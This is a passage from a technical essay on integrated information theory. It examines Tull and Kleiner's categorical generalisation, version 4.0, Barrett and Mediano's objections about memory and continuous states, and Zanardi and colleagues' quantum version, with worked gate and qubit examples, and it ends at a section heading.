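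A symmetric cut makes sense in any process theory with discarding and noise because each part of the state enters only one of the two runs of T. A cut that blocked only the influence of C on C′ would need the state of C′ twice, once to update C′ and once to update C. Version 3.0 can use directional cuts only because one can copy the state of a classical gate, whereas quantum theory has no process that copies every state.

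### Repertoires

The effect repertoire follows the same pattern. For a mechanism M and a purview P, let M′ and P′ be the rest of the system in each case. Then

eff(M, P) = (id<sub>P</sub> ⊗ disc<sub>P′</sub>) ∘ T ∘ (id<sub>M</sub> ⊗ mix<sub>M′</sub>).

This is a process from M to P. To get the repertoire, one feeds T the present state of M, with noise for the other elements, and ignores any output outside the purview. For the loop with X off, T turns "X off, Y random" into "X random, Y on", so the effect repertoire of X over Y is "Y will be on", as before.

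For the cause repertoire, the simplest choice is to run the dagger of T in place of T:

caus(M, P) = (id<sub>P</sub> ⊗ disc<sub>P′</sub>) ∘ T† ∘ (id<sub>M</sub> ⊗ mix<sub>M′</sub>).

Splitting a repertoire and extending it to the whole system work as in version 3.0, with ⊗ in place of the product of probabilities.

The dagger formula does not always give probabilities. In the first example, when A, the OR gate, is on, the formula gives a weight of 1/2 to each of the three previous states of B and C that could have turned A on, and 0 to the state in which both were off. These weights add up to 3/2, and multiplying them by 2/3 gives the cause repertoire found earlier.

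Tull and Kleiner ask for such a correction. They require only that repertoires be *weakly causal*, meaning that a causal state of the mechanism must give either a causal state of the purview or zero. (Zero covers present states with no possible past.) The plain dagger formula meets this requirement if T turns noise into noise, as it does for the loop. Otherwise, one has to rescale the result. But the preprint's definition of IIT(C) uses the plain formula and allows every causal T, so the reader has to supply the rescaling.

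Rescaling causes a further difficulty when the present state is uncertain. Suppose A is on or off with equal probability. Applying the dagger formula to this mixture gives 1/4 for each previous state of B and C, and the total is already 1. Alternatively, one can rescale the results for "on" and "off" separately and then average them:

| Previous state of B, C | A is on | A is off | Mixture, rescaled at the end | Mixture, rescaled first |
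|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 1, 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 1, 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Processes in Class always act on a mixture by averaging, so only the last column can come from a process. Tull and Kleiner claim that their formula, which rescales at the end, defines a process in Class, Quant and CStar. In Class, this works only if one applies the formula to definite states and averages the results for mixtures.

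In *Causal models in string diagrams*, Lorenz and Tull (2023) later clarified the classical case. They add a normalisation operation to the diagrams, which rescales a process's output separately for each definite input, and prove that their axioms allow at most one such operation. They also describe the two ways of handling an uncertain input, which Bart Jacobs calls Pearl-style updating (rescaling at the end) and Jeffrey-style updating (rescaling first). The two agree whenever the input is definite, so the difference does not affect version 3.0. The normalisation operation does not carry over to Quant because it relies on copying, and quantum systems have no special set of definite states on which to base it.

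### The recipe for IIT(C)

Suppose C is a process theory with discarding, completely mixed states, a dagger, and distances between causal states. Tull and Kleiner define IIT(C) as follows:

1. The systems are all triples (S, D, T) in which S consists of finitely many elements, D contains the splits of those elements into two groups, and T is causal.
2. A subsystem evolves by T with everything else held in its present state.
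3. The cuts are the symmetric cuts.
4. The effect repertoires come from T and the cause repertoires from T†.

The algorithm is then the same as for any generalised IIT. The proto-experiences are states of S, and discarding a state gives its intensity. In Class, only causal states have distances, so each proto-experience is a pair of a causal state and an intensity.

The recipe leaves much less freedom than the general definition, because once C and its distances are fixed, there is no need to choose cuts or repertoires separately for each system. One must still choose the elements of each system, and the recipe itself is one choice among many.

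Tull and Kleiner suggest two ways to relax it. A theory without a dagger can still be used if each system comes with its own "reversed time evolution", T<sup>−</sup>, in place of T†. The decomposition set can also be any finite set, not just one that comes from a list of elements.

### Parts without elements

If a system has no list of elements, it is less obvious what it means for one part to lie inside another. The appendix to Tull and Kleiner's paper defines this using only decompositions. A decomposition (A, A′) of a system S is below another decomposition (B, B′) if there is an object C such that B splits into A and C, A′ splits into B′ and C, and both routes split S into the same three pieces. For systems made of elements, this means that A's elements are among B's.

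Tull and Kleiner prove that this relation behaves like inclusion in several ways. If A is inside B and B is inside C, then A is inside C. The trivial decomposition 1 is above every other decomposition, 0 is below every other, and taking complements reverses the order. Two decompositions that are each below the other are equivalent, meaning they differ only by a reversible change within each part. Tull and Kleiner also prove that S contains each part A, in the sense that adding noise for A′ puts A into S, and discarding A′ then recovers A exactly.

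The appendix does not define the overlap of two decompositions, which would correspond to the intersection of two sets of elements. Under version 3.0, nothing that overlaps the major complex has an experience of its own. A theory without elements would need another way to state that rule.

The same appendix defines integration for any process, which could be useful outside IIT. Given a process f from S to S′, one splits both objects in two and uses noise and discarding to obtain a smaller process between each pair of corresponding parts. The integration of f is the smallest distance between f and such a pair of processes side by side. IIT's φ for repertoires is a special case. (As with repertoires, the written definition excludes only one of the trivial splits, so taken literally it gives zero.)

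Tull and Kleiner also point out that decomposition sets can describe systems that have parts but no elementary parts. For example, an infinite sequence of bits can be split into the bits at even positions and the bits at odd positions. Both parts are infinite sequences, so they can be split again in the same way. If D contains only the splits that arise like this, every part has smaller parts, so no part is a single bit. This is closer to how physics describes a region of space, which can be divided indefinitely.

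But the algorithm cannot yet handle a system with no smallest parts. Kleiner and Tull's general definition requires the number of subsystems to be finite, and the extension of IIT(C) requires a finite decomposition set. A finite set of parts always contains a nontrivial part whose only smaller part in the set is the trivial one. The objects of Class, Quant and CStar are also too small, since one can divide a finite set or a finite-dimensional space only a limited number of times. To calculate Φ for such a system, one would need a larger process theory and a guarantee that the minima and maxima in the algorithm exist.

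### Do the causes and effects deserve their names?

Tull and Kleiner acknowledge that the repertoires still lack axioms to give them a causal meaning. Weak causality is far too permissive to do this, since it would allow one to use the effect repertoires as causes and the cause repertoires as effects. Swapping them would leave all values of φ and Φ the same, because the algorithm treats the two halves of a concept identically. The fact that T is a "causal" process doesn't give the repertoires a causal meaning either, since it only means that discarding T's output is the same as discarding its input.

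Lorenz and Tull's work on causal models provides a better basis for the effect repertoire. A causal model, in the tradition of Judea Pearl, consists of variables, arrows from each variable to those it directly influences, and a process for each variable that determines its value from the values of its direct causes. Lorenz and Tull show that such a model is equivalent to a string diagram built from boxes with one output each, along with copying and discarding. An intervention replaces some of the boxes. For example, setting a variable to a fixed value means removing the box that produces it and feeding in the value instead.

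A network of gates becomes a causal model of this kind if each gate's present and next states are separate variables. The arrows then only go forwards in time, so the model has no loops even if the network does. The effect repertoire describes the result of an intervention that fixes the mechanism's present state, randomises all other present states, and lets the gates respond. A symmetric cut is also an intervention, since it replaces the gates' responses with ones that use noise for inputs from the other side of the cut. So for classical networks there is a good case for calling effect repertoires causal. However, Lorenz and Tull's framework doesn't require the noise to be uniform. Their categories have copying and discarding as basic structure, but no completely mixed state.

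The cause repertoire is harder to justify because it involves an inference. One randomises the previous state, observes the mechanism's present state, and works out which previous states could have led to it. With a uniform distribution over the past, the rescaled dagger formula is Bayes' rule. It gives the probabilities we should assign to past states, but these may not identify what caused the present state.

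*Axioms for retrodiction* (2022) gives axioms for this sort of inference, in which a process is reversed given a prior state. They apply to both classical and quantum systems. For example, the reverse of two processes in sequence should be the two reverses in the opposite order, and the reverse of an invertible process should be its inverse. Of the quantum candidates the paper compares, only the Petz recovery map satisfies all the axioms. The paper leaves open whether any candidate outside the comparison does too.

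For invertible systems such as the two-unit loop, these axioms settle the matter, because T† is already the inverse of T. But for other systems, even a full agreement on how to reverse T would not determine the cause repertoire. Take the three gates again, and suppose that B is an AND gate with inputs A and C, and C is an XOR gate with inputs A and B. One can first use Bayes' rule to reverse T as a whole, which gives a T<sup>−</sup> of the kind that Tull and Kleiner allow, and then feed in "A is on" with noise for B and C. The result is different from the usual repertoire:

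| Previous state of B, C | Rescaled T† | T reversed as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1/3 | 3/8 |
| 1, 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 1, 1 | 1/3 | 3/8 |

The last column treats all four present states of B and C as equally likely when A is on, but they would not be if all past states were equally likely. Of the six past states that turn A on, two lead to both B and C being off, two to only C being on, one to only B being on, and one to both being on. The last column also makes A more informative about C than about B, although an OR gate treats its inputs alike. This seems a good reason to prefer the usual repertoire, but it comes from a particular gate, and Tull and Kleiner's requirements allow both repertoires.

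Later work on causal models does not fill this gap, mainly because it takes the causal structure as given. Lorenz and Tull define a model by its boxes rather than by the probabilities it produces, because they already interpret the boxes as causal mechanisms. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025), a causal model is a structure-preserving map out of a category built from a graph of causes, so the graph must be given first. *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2025) adds interventions to the diagrams themselves, which makes interventions easier to reason about but does not specify which processes count as causes.

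Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, address the different question of when a coarse model is faithful to a more detailed one. Their basic condition is that intervening on the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the coarse model. This could help decide whether a gate-level description of a computer is faithful to a transistor-level one. But applying the condition requires already knowing what the interventions are at both levels, and it does not single out a cause repertoire at either.

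For quantum systems, even the causal reading of the effect repertoire is less secure. In 2023 Lorenz and Tull noted that quantum causal models still lacked a complete diagrammatic treatment like the classical one, for reasons that seemed both conceptual and technical. Their 2026 paper extends interventions to models built from quantum circuits, and they describe this extension as first steps.

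## Does the general definition reproduce the original theory, and where does it extend it?

The general definition reproduces IIT 3.0 when its inputs are IIT 3.0's systems, cuts and repertoires, apart from the discrepancies over trivial cuts and vanishing concepts. IIT(Class) uses different cuts and repertoires, so it does not reproduce IIT 3.0, which is why Tull and Kleiner call it a toy model.

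### What IIT(Class) lacks

Most of the differences come from two operations on classical states. *Copying* turns a definite state *a* into any number of copies of *a*. *Comparing* takes several inputs and returns *a* if they all equal *a*, and zero if they differ. For distributions, comparing means multiplying the probabilities state by state. A definition that must also cover quantum systems cannot rely on these operations.

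Version 3.0 first needs copying for *conditional independence*. If each element has its own rule T<sub>i</sub>, the probability of moving from s to (t₁, …, t<sub>n</sub>) must be

T₁(s)(t₁) × … × T<sub>n</sub>(s)(t<sub>n</sub>).

In a diagram, one copies the present state n times and gives each rule a copy. Deterministic networks can always be drawn this way because their present state fully determines their next state.

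IIT(Class) also allows systems in which the units' next values are not independent given the current state. An example is the earlier two-unit loop, in which X copies Y and Y takes the opposite of X's value, with a coin toss added at each step that either flips both new values or leaves both alone. Each unit's next value is now completely random, but flipping both values does not change whether they agree, so the values that follow state 00 still always differ. In IIT(Class) this gives the pair a concept with φ = 1/2, although neither unit has one alone, and Φ is also 1/2. Version 3.0 does not accept this system unless the source of the coin toss is first listed as another element.

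Directional cuts also use copying. Each element gets its own copy of the present state, and for the elements on one side of the cut, noise replaces the other side's part of that copy. The cut (C, C′) blocks the influence of C on C′ in Tull and Kleiner's paper, but the influence of C′ on C in Kleiner and Tull's. The minimum is the same under both conventions because every split occurs in both orders. Directional and symmetric cuts, however, give different results, as they did for the original loop.

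IIT(Class) also differs from version 3.0 in its repertoires, because it treats the mechanism and purview as wholes. For an effect repertoire, version 3.0 calculates the distribution for each element of the purview separately and multiplies the results. For a cause repertoire, it does the same for each element of the mechanism, then rescales the product to sum to 1.

The two methods can give different results when elements share an input. Suppose A and B are XOR gates, each of which turns on when exactly one of its inputs is on. A has inputs X and Z, and B has inputs Y and Z.

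| | Treated as a whole | Multiplied element by element |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of "X and Y are off" on A and B | A and B will agree | no constraint |
| Cause of "A and B are off" in X and Y | X and Y agreed | no constraint |

In the first row, Z is random, and both gates will equal Z. Multiplying the separate distributions loses this agreement, as if each gate had its own random Z. Presentations of version 3.0 describe this with "virtual elements", which give each gate an independent source of noise. Krohn and Ostwald (2016), in *Computing Integrated Information*, show that the virtual elements have no effect beyond this multiplication. In the second row, multiplying loses information that Bayes' rule would keep. Adding Z to the purview restores it, because A being off means that X equalled Z, and B being off means that Y equalled Z.

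This choice has a clear rationale on the effect side, because without it a correlation that comes partly from noise outside a mechanism could be attributed to that mechanism. It is harder to defend on the cause side, where the agreement between X and Y does follow from the present state of A and B.

The last difference does not involve copying. Class uses a flat distance of 1 between different states, rather than the number of units that differ. Tull and Kleiner write the earth mover's distance between distributions s and t as

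d(s, t) = the largest value of Σ f(a)s(a) − Σ f(a)t(a),

where f assigns a score to each state, and the scores of two states may not differ by more than the distance between them. Now compare knowing the exact state of n on-off units with knowing nothing. With version 3.0's distance, the result is n/2, the average number of units one would have to flip. With the flat distance, it is 1 − 1/2<sup>n</sup>. For ten units this is 5 against 0.999. No φ in IIT(Class) can be greater than 1, however large the purview, so large mechanisms have less chance to stand out than they do in version 3.0.

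### How much of version 4.0 fits

Some of the changes in version 4.0 only need new inputs to Kleiner and Tull's definition, while others need a new algorithm:

| Change in version 4.0 | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic difference replaces the earth mover's distance | new inputs |
| A cut can divide a system into more than two parts | new inputs |
| φ<sub>s</sub> picks the complex before one looks for concepts | new algorithm |
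| The size of a cut affects which one counts as the minimum | new algorithm |
| Relations join the structure, and Φ is a sum | new algorithm, and a definition of overlap |

For a system in state s, version 4.0 first picks the effect state e that the system specifies most strongly. Marshall and colleagues then measure how much a partition θ weakens this effect:

φ<sub>e</sub>(θ) = p(e | s) × log₂ [p(e | s) / p<sup>θ</sup>(e | s)].

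Here p<sup>θ</sup> is the probability after the cut. The first factor is large when the system concentrates its effect on one state, and the logarithm is large when the cut makes that state much less likely.

This can serve as a distance in Kleiner and Tull's sense, since they do not require a distance to be symmetric. Each repertoire must also record which state the system picked, and one has to replace any negative values with zero. The cause side needs slightly more. For the chosen cause state c,

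φ<sub>c</sub>(θ) = p(c | s) × log₂ [p(s | c) / p<sup>θ</sup>(s | c)].

The first factor is the probability that c came before s, but the logarithm uses the probability that c leads to s. A cause repertoire therefore has to include both backward and forward probabilities. Kleiner and Tull's definition allows this because it does not fix the space of proto-experiences.

The order of the calculation is harder to accommodate. Kleiner and Tull's algorithm computes every candidate's concepts, before and after each cut, and uses them to pick the complex. For ten units with directional cuts, this means analysing 57,002 cut systems. Albantakis and colleagues first find the complex from the cause and effect of each candidate as a whole, then work out the structure inside it. They keep only those distinctions (their term for concepts) whose causes and effects agree with the state that the whole complex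 specifies. Their distinctions therefore depend on the choice of complex, whereas the concepts in Kleiner and Tull's algorithm do not.

Normalisation changes the minimum itself. A partition that severs more connections will usually lose more information, so Marshall and colleagues divide the loss by the largest loss possible for that partition, which they prove equals the number of potential connections severed. For on-off units, the reason on the effect side is that noise replacing a unit's state matches that state half the time. Severing one connection can therefore at most halve the probability of the effect, a loss of one bit.

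In version 4.0, the minimum partition is the one with the smallest *relative* loss, but φ<sub>s</sub> is its *absolute* loss. Suppose that in a five-unit system, blocking one unit's influence on the other four loses 1 bit, and blocking two units' influence on the other three loses 1.2 bits. The relative losses are 1/4 = 0.25 and 1.2/6 = 0.2. If no other partition has a smaller loss by either measure, the second is the minimum partition and φ<sub>s</sub> is 1.2, whereas Kleiner and Tull's formula would give 1.

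The two-unit loop shows the same effect. In state 00, its next state is certain to be 01. Blocking Y's influence on X halves that probability, a loss of 1 bit out of a possible 1. Blocking both directions reduces it to a quarter, a loss of 2 bits out of a possible 2. The cause side gives the same numbers. Taking the smaller absolute loss would give 1, but the two partitions tie on relative loss. When two cause-effect states tie, Marshall and colleagues take the one with the larger φ<sub>s</sub>, and they handle tied partitions similarly. On that reading, φ<sub>s</sub> = 2.

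One could force this rule into the original definition by attaching to every repertoire a table of all its split versions and defining the "distance" as a lookup in that table. But almost any calculation would fit the definition that way.

The relations in version 4.0 also need structure that Kleiner and Tull's definition lacks. Overlapping causes or effects must agree on the state of the units they share, but the definition has no notion of overlap, and its Q-shape has only one entry for each mechanism. Intensity in the definition is also a maximum, while Φ in version 4.0 is a sum. Version 4.0 is therefore not a generalised IIT in their sense, although it still involves finding the least damaging cut of each candidate and then choosing the candidate for which that cut does the most damage.

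### Systems with memory

Barrett and Mediano (2019) argue in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* that Φ can be a fundamental physical quantity only if it has a value for every physical system and no other formula fits IIT's axioms equally well. They give three reasons why version 3.0 doesn't meet these conditions: it requires systems without memory, it requires a suitable set of states, and it uses distances that nothing in the theory singles out. Kleiner and Tull reply to all three and try to remove the restriction to discrete time.

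Memory is a problem because IIT starts from the probability of the next state given the present one. Barrett and Mediano's example is a random walk, a number S that goes up or down by 1 at each step with equal probability. Suppose we record only whether S is above some threshold. If it is above now, will it still be above at the next step? If S is just above the threshold, the probability is 1/2, and if S is any higher, it is 1. The answer is therefore

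1 − q/2,

where q is the probability that S is just above the threshold. The recorded bit does not determine q, which depends on the walk's history.

IIT usually handles missing information by treating all possibilities as equally likely, but S has infinitely many possible values. One could treat the first N values above the threshold as equally likely, which gives 1 − 1/(2N), and then let N grow. The result approaches 1, which would mean that the bit never changes, but the bit does keep changing because a random walk of this kind always returns to the threshold eventually.

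Kleiner and Tull suggest working with trajectories. To find the effect of a mechanism M on a purview P, one fixes M in its present state, averages over all states of the other elements, and follows the distribution of P through time. This gives a distribution for every time t, so one must still choose t. In discrete time, they use the neighbouring steps. In continuous time, they think the most reasonable choice is the limit as t goes to infinity for effects, and to minus infinity for causes, if these limits exist.

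To test this, let the two-unit loop run in continuous time. The units follow the same rules, but each updates at random moments, once per second on average. If X is off now and Y is random, the probability that Y is on after t seconds is

1/2 + (1/2)e<sup>−t</sup> sin t.

The φ of X's effect on Y is the distance of this probability from 1/2. It starts at zero, peaks at about 0.16 after 0.8 seconds, and then decays. In the limit it is exactly zero, because the system's state no longer depends on its initial state. The φ of every other effect is also zero in the limit, so Φ = 0.

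The same result holds for any system that has finitely many states, jumps between them at random, at fixed rates, and can get from any state to any other. Its distribution settles to the same limit whatever the starting state, so fixing the mechanism makes no difference to any element of the purview, and every φ is zero. An effect survives only if the system can get stuck in different ways depending on where it starts, like a switch that can never turn off once it is on. Such a permanent memory seems an odd requirement for consciousness at the present moment.

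A strictly periodic system has the opposite problem. In the original loop, with X off and Y random, the probability that Y is on cycles through 1, 1/2, 0, 1/2, so it has no limit. Kleiner and Tull would avoid this by using neighbouring steps, but a frictionless mass on a spring also repeats forever and has no neighbouring steps. Averaging over a cycle doesn't help either, because the loop's average is 1/2, which again gives φ = 0.

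The limit for causes has a further difficulty, because a random rule gives probabilities only for what happens next. Determining a trajectory into the past also requires a probability distribution over past states.

Kleiner and Tull mention two alternatives to limits. One is to use the distribution's rate of change at the present moment, but rates of change add up to zero, so they do not form a probability distribution. The other is to use a fixed time interval, which works for the continuous loop but makes φ depend on the interval. IIT's rule is to choose the time scale that gives the largest integrated information. This seems a better fit than an infinite limit, although a largest value may not always exist.

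None of these choices solves the problem of memory. Kleiner and Tull assume that a system's present state determines its trajectory, which is true when physicists describe the state completely. Neither a neuron's firing record nor the threshold bit is a complete state. Barrett and colleagues point out that IIT must calculate how one part evolves when nothing is known about the present state of another. Assigning probabilities to that state is not enough if the evolution also depends on what came before.

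Replacing the threshold bit with the full position S, which has no memory, would not solve the problem. IIT is supposed to compare all possible descriptions of a system and choose the one with the largest value, so the bit remains a candidate, and its value remains undefined.

Barrett and Mediano also consider treating all past histories of length k as equally likely and letting k grow. This fails for systems like the random walk, where the results may not converge.

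### Continuous states

Treating all states as equally likely works for a finite set or a bounded interval, but not for the whole real line, where a constant probability density integrates to either zero or infinity instead of 1. Barrett and Mediano give the example of a neuron's membrane voltage, which has no precise upper or lower limit.

Kleiner and Tull propose replacing the uniform distribution with a reference measure, which assigns a size to each set of states without requiring the total to be finite. On the real line this would be ordinary length. One then averages over a "sufficiently large" region of finite size around the present state. The result can always be rescaled into a probability distribution, because averaging probabilities over a region of finite size gives a finite total, although Kleiner and Tull worry that this might not be possible.

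The main difficulty is choosing the region over which to average. Suppose two units, X and Y, each hold a real number and copy the other's at each step. If X is 0 now, Y will be 0 next. To measure how much this constrains Y, we compare it with what happens when X is random. If X is uniformly distributed between −R and R, so is Y, and its average distance from 0 is R/2. The φ of X's effect is therefore R/2, which grows without limit as the region grows. The reference measure determines how to average within a region, but the proposal gives no rule for choosing R.

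Even a bounded range does not settle which measure to use. Treating all concentrations of a chemical between two limits as equally likely is different from treating all values of its logarithm as equally likely. Kleiner and Tull say that every relevant classical system has a canonical measure, and for some variables physics may well determine one. But a theory that applies to every possible description of a system would need a way to identify the right measure for each.

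A different approach is to divide the continuous range into finitely many states. Barrett and Mediano reply that this would need a canonical way to make the division and a proof that Φ stays bounded over all possible divisions. With version 4.0's measure, an integrated-information value can grow without bound in an idealised case. If a unit perfectly copies another with n equally likely levels, cutting the connection reduces the probability of the right value from 1 to 1/n. The loss is log₂ n, which is 3 bits for 8 levels and 10 bits for 1,024. Noise would prevent such perfect copying in a real system, so this example does not show that Φ is infinite for real brains, but the proof would have to use facts about noise.

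A similar difficulty arises for Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, which measures how quickly a system produces new information. Its definition also uses discrete divisions, but it takes the least upper bound over all of them, and the result is well defined for systems whose long-run averages do not depend on where they start. Barrett and Mediano suggest that something similar might work for integrated information. Krohn and Ostwald instead calculate repertoires from the joint distribution of two successive states, without intervening on the system. This makes it easier to write formulas for continuous variables, but it still requires a distribution for the earlier state.

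Kleiner and Tull offer their extensions to show that one can change the repertoires without changing the rest of the algorithm, and their examples support this claim. They do not regard the extensions as "satisfying as a general definition of IIT". The examples also do not provide a usable value of Φ for a brain.

### Which distance?

Barrett and Mediano's remaining objection is that IIT 3.0 needs a distance between states and a distance between distributions, but has no principled way to choose either. If two states differ by 1 in each of n units, three standard formulas put them at distance n, √n and 1. For on-off units, IIT 3.0 uses the formula that gives n, and the flat distance in Class is the one that gives 1. The earth mover's distance is only one of many ways to compare distributions. Barrett and Mediano cite simulations in which such choices profoundly changed the behaviour of integration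 measures, even for small systems.

Kleiner and Tull's appeal to felt similarity does not fit version 3.0's own distance, and it cannot apply to every comparison the algorithm makes. The algorithm uses distances to find the φ of each mechanism and to determine which system is conscious, so it must compare repertoires for many candidates that turn out to have no experience, and so no felt similarity for the distances to match. Reports about colours could still rule out some distances, because the distance between two complete experiences is a sum of distances between repertoires. But many distances between repertoires might fit the same reports.

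Version 4.0 has a better answer to part of the objection. Intrinsic difference is computed for one chosen state, so it needs no distance between states. If Albantakis and colleagues are right that their postulates allow no other measure, the arbitrariness disappears without any appeal to felt similarity. This does not address the objections about memory and continuous states, which Barrett and colleagues raise against version 4.0.

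Barrett and Mediano think the only solution to those two problems may be to stop referring to past and future states. A new theory would calculate integrated information from the shape of a system's present state, perhaps the configuration of the brain's electromagnetic field. They accept that this would make IIT less about causal mechanisms.

Kleiner and Tull's definition could accommodate much of this, because one could derive both repertoires from the present configuration of a field. The main obstacle is again that the definition allows only finitely many subsystems, while a region of a continuous field contains infinitely many smaller regions. Kleiner and Tull suggest that an infinite index set for the subsystems might solve this, but do not work out the details.

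## What does the theory become for quantum systems?

A qubit has a continuum of possible states, but it avoids the problem that the real line caused for version 3.0 because every finite-dimensional quantum system has a natural state of pure noise, the completely mixed state. IIT can use this state wherever it needs a uniform distribution. In *Towards Quantum Integrated Information Theory*, Zanardi, Tomka and Campos Venuti (2018) rewrote version 3.0 in this way for networks of qudits, quantum systems with d levels each (a qubit has d = 2). They want a measure of integration for quantum information processing and for classifying phases of quantum matter, and they stress that they are not trying to account for any quantum features of consciousness. They regard their version as one of several possible.

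### Channels, noise and trace distance

The state of the network is a density matrix, and its time evolution T is a trace-preserving, completely positive map, or *channel*. Zanardi and colleagues consider only *unital* channels, which turn noise into noise, and describe this restriction as a technical simplification. The restriction guarantees that every purview is pure noise when the mechanism's state is unknown. Every reversible quantum evolution (a *unitary*) is unital, but resetting a qubit to 0 is not.

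Zanardi and colleagues use the same repertoires as IIT(C), with T for effects and T† for causes. In both cases everything outside the mechanism starts as noise, which they compare to a medium at infinite temperature with one small region cooled. The repertoires describe how much the cold region shows up elsewhere one step later or earlier. Unlike IIT 3.0, Zanardi and colleagues do not multiply repertoires element by element, because that would destroy entanglement.

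The quantum version of the theory uses the *trace distance* between two density matrices, which is half the sum of the absolute values of the eigenvalues of their difference. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the best possible measurement can tell the two states apart. A pure state is at distance 1/2 from noise for one qubit and 3/4 for two. For ordinary probability distributions, the trace distance equals the flat version of the earth mover's distance used in Class.

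They find φ, core causes and core effects as in version 3.0, then pack all the concepts into one operator:

C(T) = ½ Σ φ(M) |M, x⟩⟨M, x| ⊗ ρ<sup>x</sup>(M).

The sum runs over every mechanism M and over x = cause and x = effect. The middle factor is a label that keeps the concepts apart, and ρ<sup>x</sup>(M) is the repertoire at the core purview, with noise on the other qudits. Because of the labels, the trace distance between two such operators is

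D = ¼ Σ ‖φ₁(M) ρ₁<sup>x</sup>(M) − φ₂(M) ρ₂<sup>x</sup>(M)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute eigenvalues. Φ is the smallest D between the network and any version of it cut into two parts, with symmetric cuts. If a cut destroys a concept, φ₂ is zero and the concept contributes φ₁/2, whatever its repertoires were. The formula therefore needs no special "null concept".

### Two qubits that swap

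The simplest example is a pair of qubits that swap states at each step. Suppose both are in the same pure state ψ.

The swap moves qubit 1's state to qubit 2, so qubit 1's effect repertoire over qubit 2 is ψ, at distance 1/2 from noise. Its effect repertoire over itself is noise, because qubit 1 receives whatever state qubit 2 had. A swap is its own inverse, so its cause repertoires are the same as its effect repertoires. Each qubit therefore has a concept with φ = 1/2, whose core cause and core effect are both the other qubit. The pair has φ = 0, because letting each qubit constrain only the other reproduces the pair's repertoires exactly.

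There is only one way to cut the network. After the cut, each qubit receives noise, so both concepts vanish. Each contributes 1/4, so Φ = 1/2. The earlier classical loop had Φ = 1 with symmetric cuts. The values differ only because Kleiner and Tull add the changes in the cause and effect halves of a concept, while Zanardi and colleagues average them.

This example isn't specifically quantum, since two ordinary bits could swap in the same way. Zanardi and colleagues also study a partial swap, e<sup>itS</sup>, where S is the swap and t runs from 0 (no change) to π/2 (a full swap). Halfway through this range, each qubit's φ is about 0.40 over the pair and 0.25 over either qubit alone, so the pair becomes its core purview. The core purviews change at cos²t = 2/3 and cos²t = 1/3, and Φ jumps at both points. A process that swapped the qubits with some probability and otherwise left them alone would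 not have this intermediate range where the pair is the core purview.

### Constraint without integration

Zanardi and colleagues also define an average cause-effect information. For every mechanism and purview, including the empty ones, one takes the distance of the repertoire from noise, then averages over all the pairs. They compare three operations on two qubits. The third is the CNOT gate, which flips a target qubit if a control qubit is 1. The table adds the values of Φ, with both qubits in state 1:

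| Operation | Average cause-effect information | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (nothing changes) | 15/64 | 0 |
| Swap | 15/64 | 1/2 |
| CNOT | 11/64 as published | 1/2 |

They find it counter-intuitive that the identity, which does nothing, scores as high as a swap and higher than a real interaction, and they advise handling the quantity with care. For n qubits, the identity scores 1 − (7/8)<sup>n</sup>, which is 0.74 for ten qubits, because a qubit left alone constrains its own past and future perfectly. This does not raise Φ, since no cut makes any difference to qubits that never interact.

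The published figure for CNOT seems to be an error. Under the published definitions, five of the sixteen distances are 1/2, one is 3/4 and the rest are zero, which gives 13/64. Leaving out the target's repertoire over both qubits gives 11/64. In that repertoire, each qubit is random on its own but the two are perfectly correlated, because both depend on the unknown control. The ranking of the three operations is the same with either value.

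Zanardi and colleagues also report that even the identity can have Φ = 3/4 if the two qubits start in a Bell state, which is maximally entangled. They call this "entanglement activated integration". The pair does have a concept with φ = 3/4, since neither qubit constrains anything alone. But cutting T has no effect when T is the identity, so their definition gives Φ = 0 rather than 3/4. A positive value requires splitting the state as well, by replacing the entangled pair with two separate random qubits. Kleiner and Tull's general definition allows this, because each cut system comes with its own cut state. The concept then vanishes and Φ is 3/8, or 3/4 if one adds the cause and effect halves instead of averaging them.

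### From zero to exponentially large Φ

Because Φ is defined for any number of qudits, Zanardi and colleagues can ask how it grows with network size, much as physicists classify phases of matter. Networks that only move states around, like the swap, have low Φ. If the qubits form two or more separate cycles, cutting between the cycles changes nothing, so Φ = 0. In a single cycle of more than two qubits, the least damaging cut isolates one qubit. This destroys three concepts (its own and those of its two neighbours), so Φ = 3/4 however long the cycle is.

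At the other extreme is what they call the holistic phase, in which log₂ Φ grows in proportion to the number of qubits. Their example has an interaction that involves all n qubits at once. Write Z for the operator that multiplies a state by −1 when an odd number of qubits are 1, and let the network evolve by e<sup>itZ</sup> from a state in which every qubit is in |+⟩, an equal superposition of 0 and 1. At t = π/4, every set of two or more qubits has φ of at least 1/2. Any cut divides at least 2<sup>n−1</sup> − 1 of these sets and destroys their concepts, so

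Φ ≥ (2<sup>n−1</sup> − 1)/4.

For ten qubits the bound is about 128. In their simulations, Φ roughly doubled with each qubit added.

But the bound does not require quantum effects. When the rest of the network is noise, the qubits in any smaller set either all stay in |+⟩ or all flip to the opposite superposition, |−⟩, with equal probability. This is the earlier example of a coin toss that flips two units together, with the same φ of 1/2. A network of n ordinary bits in IIT(Class), all flipped or all left alone by one coin toss, meets the same exponential bound. As before, version 3.0 would not accept such a network as it stands.

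Interactions between two qubits at a time seem to give much lower values. Zanardi and colleagues simulated four such networks, some arranged in rings and others with every pair connected. Φ grew roughly as n<sup>2.4</sup> in one of the rings and n<sup>2.0</sup> in one of the fully connected networks. They call the results preliminary, and large networks require too much computation. For every cut, there are about 9<sup>n</sup>/2 ways to split mechanisms and purviews, or 1.7 billion for ten qubits. They also prove that φ respects locality. When interactions are local, influence spreads at a limited speed, so the φ of a mechanism over a distant purview is exponentially small until the influence has had time to arrive.

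When a network evolves by a randomly chosen unitary, a mechanism's φ over any small purview is exponentially small in the size of the network, because the evolution entangles the qubits so thoroughly that the state of each small group is close to noise. In a ten-qubit network, for example, the average distance from noise over a single-qubit purview is below 0.03, out of a possible 0.5. Zanardi and colleagues suggest that entanglement may play a "negative" role here. But the result covers only small purviews. The whole network's repertoire over itself is a pure state, which is as far from noise as a state can be, so random unitaries could still have a large Φ.

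### Is this theory IIT(Quant)?

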